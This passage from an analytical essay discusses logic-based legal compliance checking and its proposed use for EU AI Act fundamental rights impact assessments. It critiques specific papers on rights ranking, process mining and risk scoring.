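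Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in the translation. Being permitted to do something is different from doing it eventually, and they see no reason to expect sensible results from treating the two as the same. They classify the sequences of events directly, using standard temporal logic. Their formula for an illegal sequence is:

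```
F ( ¬CourtOrder ∧ ( Medical ∨ ( Personal ∧ ¬F Destroyed ) ) )
```

One formula describes the sequences in which, at some point, there is no court order and the organisation either collects medical information or collects personal information that it never destroys. This formula gives the right answer in Governatori's case. Two similar formulas describe the sequences with no violation and those in which every violation is repaired.

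Alechina and colleagues are right that temporal logic can express these norms, and Governatori had already conceded that he had shown only the failure of one formalisation. His remaining objection is that a person has to do the legal reasoning before writing the formula. For the formula above, someone had to work out that a court order permits the collection of personal information and therefore also of medical information. In defeasible deontic logic, the encoder writes each provision as a separate rule and the program works out how they interact. Working out the interactions by hand is easy for three provisions but much harder for the 176 rules of the telecommunications trial. If parliament added an exception, the encoder could add one rule and a ranking, while someone using the direct formulas would have to reconsider each formula the exception affected.

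Formulas written after such an analysis can still be useful, although Governatori calls them useless. An organisation with a few stable norms and a large, complicated process might reasonably pay a lawyer to classify the outcomes once, then use a model checker to check the paths.

### Explaining a verdict

A compliance officer who receives a report of a violation needs to know the reason for it. Regorous gives part of the reason by identifying the task and the rule involved. But further facts can overturn a legal conclusion, so the officer may also want to know whether any would change the result.

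*Stable Normative Explanations*, a 2022 paper by Governatori, Olivieri, Rotolo and colleagues, makes this second question precise. A set of facts explains a conclusion if the rules derive the conclusion from those facts. The explanation is stable if the conclusion still follows no matter which consistent facts are added. In the bank example, "there is an account" explains the duty to keep it in credit, but this explanation is unstable because the customer may turn out to be a VIP. "There is an account and the customer is a VIP" is a stable explanation of the permission to leave it empty, since none of the bank's other rules can defeat rule b3.

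The paper's example concerns credit licences. One explanation for why a person may engage in credit activities is that they act on behalf of a licensed employer. This explanation is unstable, because an employee who fails to pay a debt counts as insolvent, insolvency leads to a ban, and the ban outranks the permission. The paper lists holding a licence oneself as a stable explanation, but under its printed rules the same unpaid debt would block that permission too, because nothing ranks the licence rule above the ban. The ranking was probably left out by accident, but a user who relied on the explanation would wrongly believe that holding a licence guaranteed permission.

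Testing stability also takes a lot of computation. The program can compute what follows from one set of facts in polynomial time, but to confirm that nothing could overturn a conclusion, it may have to consider a huge number of combinations of further facts. Governatori and colleagues prove that the problem is coNP-complete. They conclude that a system that questions users until it has settled their legal position isn't feasible in general without heuristics, which they leave to future work. An officer can still quickly check whether a particular fact would change the conclusion by adding it and running the rules again.

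## Assessing an AI system under the EU AI Act

*Automating Business Process Compliance for the EU AI Act* (Novelli, Governatori and Rotolo, 2023) proposes using compliance checking on AI systems. The Act's heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Some of these duties fall on providers, who develop the systems, and others on deployers, the organisations that use them. Certain deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which examines how their use of a system may affect people's rights.

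Novelli and colleagues give four guidelines for automating the FRIA. Organisations should turn it into a standard procedure, modelled on the data protection impact assessment that EU law already requires. They should formalise that procedure with existing methods of compliance checking, and those methods should be transparent and explainable. The automation should also be complete, covering both the obligations that apply to a system and the balancing of the legal values it affects.

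Novelli and colleagues reject machine learning because the assessment must be transparent. They object that a model trained on the Act's public register of AI systems to assess new ones would not be fully transparent, and that it might itself be a high-risk system in need of a FRIA.

The second objection is weak. The Act mostly classifies systems by their use, and helping a company write an assessment isn't one of the high-risk uses it lists. If it were, a rule-based tool might need a FRIA too, because the list of AI technologies the European Union added to the Act in 2026 includes "symbolic AI and expert systems". Transparency is the better argument for rules, since a compliance officer can read a defeasible rule and dispute it.

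### What the law now requires

The 2023 paper relied on the European Parliament's draft, under which every deployer of a high-risk system had to carry out a FRIA. Article 27 of the Act as adopted requires one only from public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It exempts systems for critical infrastructure. A private manufacturer that ranks job applicants with AI therefore needs no FRIA, though it still has a deployer's other duties.

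The article, which RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces, requires the deployer to describe:

- the processes in which it will use the system, and for how long and how often
- the groups of people the system is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

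The deployer must do this before first using the system, report the results to the market surveillance authority, and update the information when it changes. The 2025 chapter by Ferrigno and colleagues also mentions a six-week window for equality bodies and others to comment. That window was in the Parliament's draft but isn't in Article 27, so someone encoding the rule from the chapter would create a duty that doesn't exist.

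None of these duties applies yet. The 2026 amendments moved the start date for the systems that Article 27 covers from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products, the start date is 2 August 2028. The rules will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

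The amended Article 27 lets deployers reuse parts of their data protection assessment, which is close to what the first guideline recommends. It also requires the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to develop a questionnaire template, "including through an automated tool". The Commission has released a draft for comment (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). An automated questionnaire can collect answers without testing them against any rule, so the official tool could do much less than Novelli and colleagues want.

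### Rotolo's view of AI regulation

Ferrigno, Rotolo and their co-authors divide AI regulation into three approaches. The first relies on liability and sanctions for harm. The second is compliance by design, in which engineers build legal requirements into the system. The third, which the AI Act follows, is risk mitigation, in which organisations take preventive measures and sanctions are a last resort. The chapter calls the effectiveness of all three uncertain and suggests that AI may be the only effective means of detecting violations. This suggestion is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper's rejection of machine learning, although detecting violations differs from assessing a system in advance.

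Ferrigno and colleagues argue that the law can't turn broad principles into precise instructions as fast as AI develops, so developers and deployers have to apply fundamental rights themselves. Companies, especially small ones, may be unprepared for that. They also criticise the Act for classifying systems by intended use, because this can settle the balance between rights before anyone has looked at the circumstances.

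Their alternative builds on the methodology in *AI Risk Assessment* (Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, 2024), a paper Rotolo co-wrote. That methodology assesses risk using concrete scenarios instead of broad areas of application. The resulting assessment has two layers. The first is a check on whether using the system would violate legal obligations, which protects rights indirectly. The second is an evaluation of the effect on the rights themselves.

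### Checking obligations from a system's logs

The first layer uses the 2010 checking algorithm, so it needs a model of the process. Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that a model is usually unavailable and, for machine learning, may not exist. But the Act requires high-risk systems to log their activities automatically, and process mining can reconstruct an approximate model from logs.

A log entry typically contains a case, an event and a time. The mining program puts each case's events in order and records which events follow which. The model places two events in sequence if one always comes before the other, and allows either order if both occur. Someone must then annotate the tasks, as for any other process.

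Suppose an employer introduces a high-risk tool that ranks applicants, including its own staff when they apply for promotion. Article 26 of the Act requires the employer to inform the workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses the tool. In simplified form:

```
h1:  HighRiskTool, Workplace  ⇒  O ¬UseTool
h2:  WorkersInformed          ⇒  P UseTool
h2 > h1
```

The employer's logs show that two offices did things in a different order:

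| Office | First event | Second event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turin | Workers receive the notice | Tool ranks applicants | No violation |
| Genoa | Tool ranks applicants | Workers receive the notice | Violation |

The mined model allows both orders, so the process complies on some paths but not all. The late notice in Genoa makes later use lawful but does not undo the violation. Mining programs often leave out rare sequences to keep the model readable, but those sequences may be the ones that matter for compliance. If Genoa were the only one of fifty offices with the wrong order, the violation might not appear in the model.

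The example also assumes that somebody has combined two sets of records. The hiring tool logs its rankings, but the notice is probably in the personnel department's email. A program with only the tool's log would find no notice in either office and report two violations. With both sets, it could establish that the department sent an email, but not whether the email explained the tool or reached everyone affected.

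Timing is a bigger problem for the FRIA, because the deployer must complete it before first use, when it has no logs of its own. Novelli and colleagues don't discuss this. The deployer could use logs from the provider's tests or from another organisation, but that organisation's staff may use the system differently. Process mining seems better suited to keeping an assessment up to date and to checking continuing duties, such as human oversight.

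In 2024, Amantea, Governatori and colleagues developed a similar approach without Rotolo in *A BPM methodology for Artificial Intelligence Compliance*. Their example is a hospital's waiting list for interventional radiology, which two doctors used to manage by hand. An algorithm now proposes the timetable from clinical records, staff rosters and available equipment, and a person can correct it. Some limits are strict, such as the need to operate within 72 hours of a hip fracture. A program could easily check that limit if the log recorded both the injury and the operation.

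Amantea and colleagues accept that nobody can check a black-box system that produces no logs, and think it would fail the Act's requirements anyway. But they expect process mining to reveal a black-box process's complete structure from partial logs, which is too optimistic. A log may show that the algorithm received a patient's file and moved the patient down the list, but the order of events doesn't explain why. The hospital's system also learns from staff corrections, so a model mined from last month's log may describe behaviour that has since changed.

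### Weighing the rights

The second layer needs a different kind of rule, because a system can affect a right without breaking a specific obligation. In the 2023 and 2025 papers, "Promotes" means that using the system in a given situation supports a right, and "Demotes" means that it hinders one. Ferrigno and colleagues give the example of a university that allocates scholarships with AI:

| Design | Rights promoted | Rights demoted |
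|---|---|---|
| Students consent and the university stores little data | Privacy, non-discrimination, dignity | None |
| No consent; transparent; selects by low income | Social assistance | Privacy |
| No consent; transparent; selects by academic record | Merit | Privacy |

To choose between rights, the assessor ranks them with the ⊗ operator from reparation chains. In "privacy ⊗ public health", privacy has priority, but public health becomes the preferred right in situations where the system demotes privacy. The operator means something different here, because promoting public health doesn't compensate the people whose privacy the system has invaded.

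A ranking holds only under stated conditions, so it can change from one use to another. Ferrigno and colleagues connect this with "definitional balancing", in which a court resolves a conflict between rights and states a rule for similar cases. The court asks whether the goal is legitimate, whether the measure is suitable and necessary, and whether its benefits outweigh the harm to the right. New facts can overturn the result. Police use of facial recognition might pass the test if it improves public safety and less intrusive methods would not work, then fail once evidence of bias against a minority appears.

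The chapter sets out the assessment in eight steps, illustrated here mainly with its example of a system for booking medical appointments:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. State the system's purpose | Scheduling patients' visits |
| 2. List the scenarios of use | Find free slots, retrieve appointments, book one |
| 3. Describe each scenario's features | The patient's name, illness and request |
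| 4. Identify the obligations | Ask for consent to process personal data |
| 5. Identify the rights involved | Privacy, health, non-discrimination |
| 6. Decide which rights each scenario promotes or demotes | Lack of encryption demotes privacy |
| 7. Rank the rights where necessary | Health comes before data protection when a life is in danger |
| 8. Reason about the result | Find out which rights the system protects |

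With a general-purpose model, the assessor must first list the types of work people might use it for. For a language model that writes legal texts, these might include judicial decisions and legislative drafting, each with its own scenarios.

The program does only the last step, so a person has to supply everything else, including the answers to the hardest legal questions. The logic has no rule for deciding whether a measure is necessary, so the assessor must decide that beforehand and express the answer in the ranking. "Demotes" also has no degrees, so a system that reveals a patient's postcode and one that reveals a psychiatric diagnosis both demote privacy, although the risk model behind the method distinguishes levels of severity.

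### Turning the ranking into a score

Both papers convert the ranking into a number. With x for a right's position in the ranking and y for the number of rights in it, the 2025 score is:

```
score  =  sum of y/x for the chosen rights  −  sum of y/x for the demoted rights
```

The 2023 version uses 1/x in place of y/x and counts promoted rights instead of chosen ones. In both versions, rights near the top of the ranking have more weight.

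The chapter's main example is a deadly pandemic in which a provider trains an AI system on clinical data without the patients' consent. Privacy ranks above public health. The system demotes privacy and promotes public health, so the reasoning moves down the ranking and chooses public health. (One printed formula states that privacy is not demoted, which would make privacy the chosen right, but the surrounding text makes clear that this is a slip.)

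Ferrigno and colleagues don't calculate the score for this example. A hand calculation with their formula gives 2/2 for public health minus 2/1 for privacy, or −1. The 2023 formula gives 1/2 − 1/1 = −0.5. Both scores are negative, so they count against the system for pursuing public health, even though under the reasoning, public health is the right to pursue.

Reversing the ranking changes the 2025 score to 2/1 − 2/2 = +1, though the system, data and patients are the same. The chapter supports both rankings. Its pandemic example puts privacy first, but its illustration for step 7 puts health above data protection when a life is in danger, as it is in a deadly pandemic. An assessor could defend either ranking, and the two produce scores with opposite signs.

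The length of the ranking also matters, even if the extra rights have nothing to do with the case. Under the chapter's reasoning, a lower-ranked right is also "chosen" if it doesn't conflict with the right already chosen, whether or not the system promotes it. The next table, also calculated by hand, adds such rights to the end of the ranking and assumes that the same reasoning extends to a list of four:

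| Ranking | 2023 score | 2025 score |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy, public health | −0.5 | −1 |
| Public health, privacy | +0.5 | +1 |
| Privacy, public health, one unaffected right | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Privacy, public health, two unaffected rights | −0.5 | +0.33 |

Two irrelevant rights are enough to make the 2025 score positive. If the assessor leaves them in the ranking but doesn't count them as chosen, the score falls to −2. The 2023 formula avoids this problem because it excludes rights the system doesn't promote or demote.

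Ferrigno and colleagues then use the score to minimise legal risk by finding the set of scenarios with the highest total. Because the scores add up, the best set contains every scenario with a positive score. The pandemic system, which scores −1, would be dropped from a product that had at least one use with a positive score. But if it were the product's only use, its risk would count as minimal, because the definition excludes the empty set, which represents the option of not deploying the system. The 2023 paper did allow for a minimum acceptable score.

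### Objections to scoring, and other methods

A more basic objection to any such number comes from the project description *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept*, which points out that the word "risk" implies quantification, while risks to fundamental rights call for a qualitative approach. Ferrigno and colleagues could reply that their method is qualitative, since the assessor only has to rank rights, and that they describe the formulas as heuristics. But the formulas turn that ranking into exact weights, in which the first right counts twice as much as the second and three times as much as the third. The chapter gives no legal reason for those proportions.

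Adding the results together creates another problem because a benefit to one group can cancel out harm to another. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method for EU-funded AI researchers that avoids this by rating likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, with no numerical scores and no averaging across rights. A serious threat to privacy therefore stays visible even if the system greatly benefits public health. The assessor still has to decide whether the benefit justifies the threat, but has to do so openly.

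Another 2025 paper by Rotolo and colleagues, *Normative Risk Assessment in the AI Act* (Ferrigno, Billi et al.), may be a better direction than the score. It introduces DLRisk, a framework based on defeasible deontic logic that ranks rights, derives demotions from the facts of a scenario, and detects collisions between rights and the context in which an organisation uses the system. The paper presents the result as an explainable assessment of the trade-offs. Such an explanation would be more useful to a regulator than a score of −1, because it would identify the ranking and the facts the conclusion depends on.

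Other groups have built more conventional tools. *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* (Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, 2025) combines a questionnaire with a matrix in a method called FRIAct, and tries it on a use case called LoanLens. Catalonia's data protection authority, APDCAT, has released a free desktop program that rates four risk indicators for each affected right, according to *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026). These tools are easier to adopt than a logic because nobody has to encode rules. They structure an assessor's judgements, whereas Rotolo's approach is meant to derive conclusions from norms and facts and to revise them when either changes.

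Rotolo's approach to the AI Act is at an earlier stage than these tools. Neither the 2023 paper nor the 2025 chapter reports a working program or a test on a real AI system, and the chapter leaves a full formal model and effective algorithms to future work. *Models of Normative Risk for AI systems*, a research plan at his university, the University of Bologna, is meant to supply tools as well as methods.

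EUSAiR, the sandbox project that Rotolo coordinates, helped to fund the chapter, and sandboxes would be a natural place to test the method. The 2026 amendments require every member state, alone or jointly with others, to have at least one national AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027, four months before the FRIA becomes compulsory. A sandbox trial can include use in real-world conditions, so it could produce the logs that a deployer lacks before first use. It would also let researchers check whether different assessors of the same system rank the rights in the same order.
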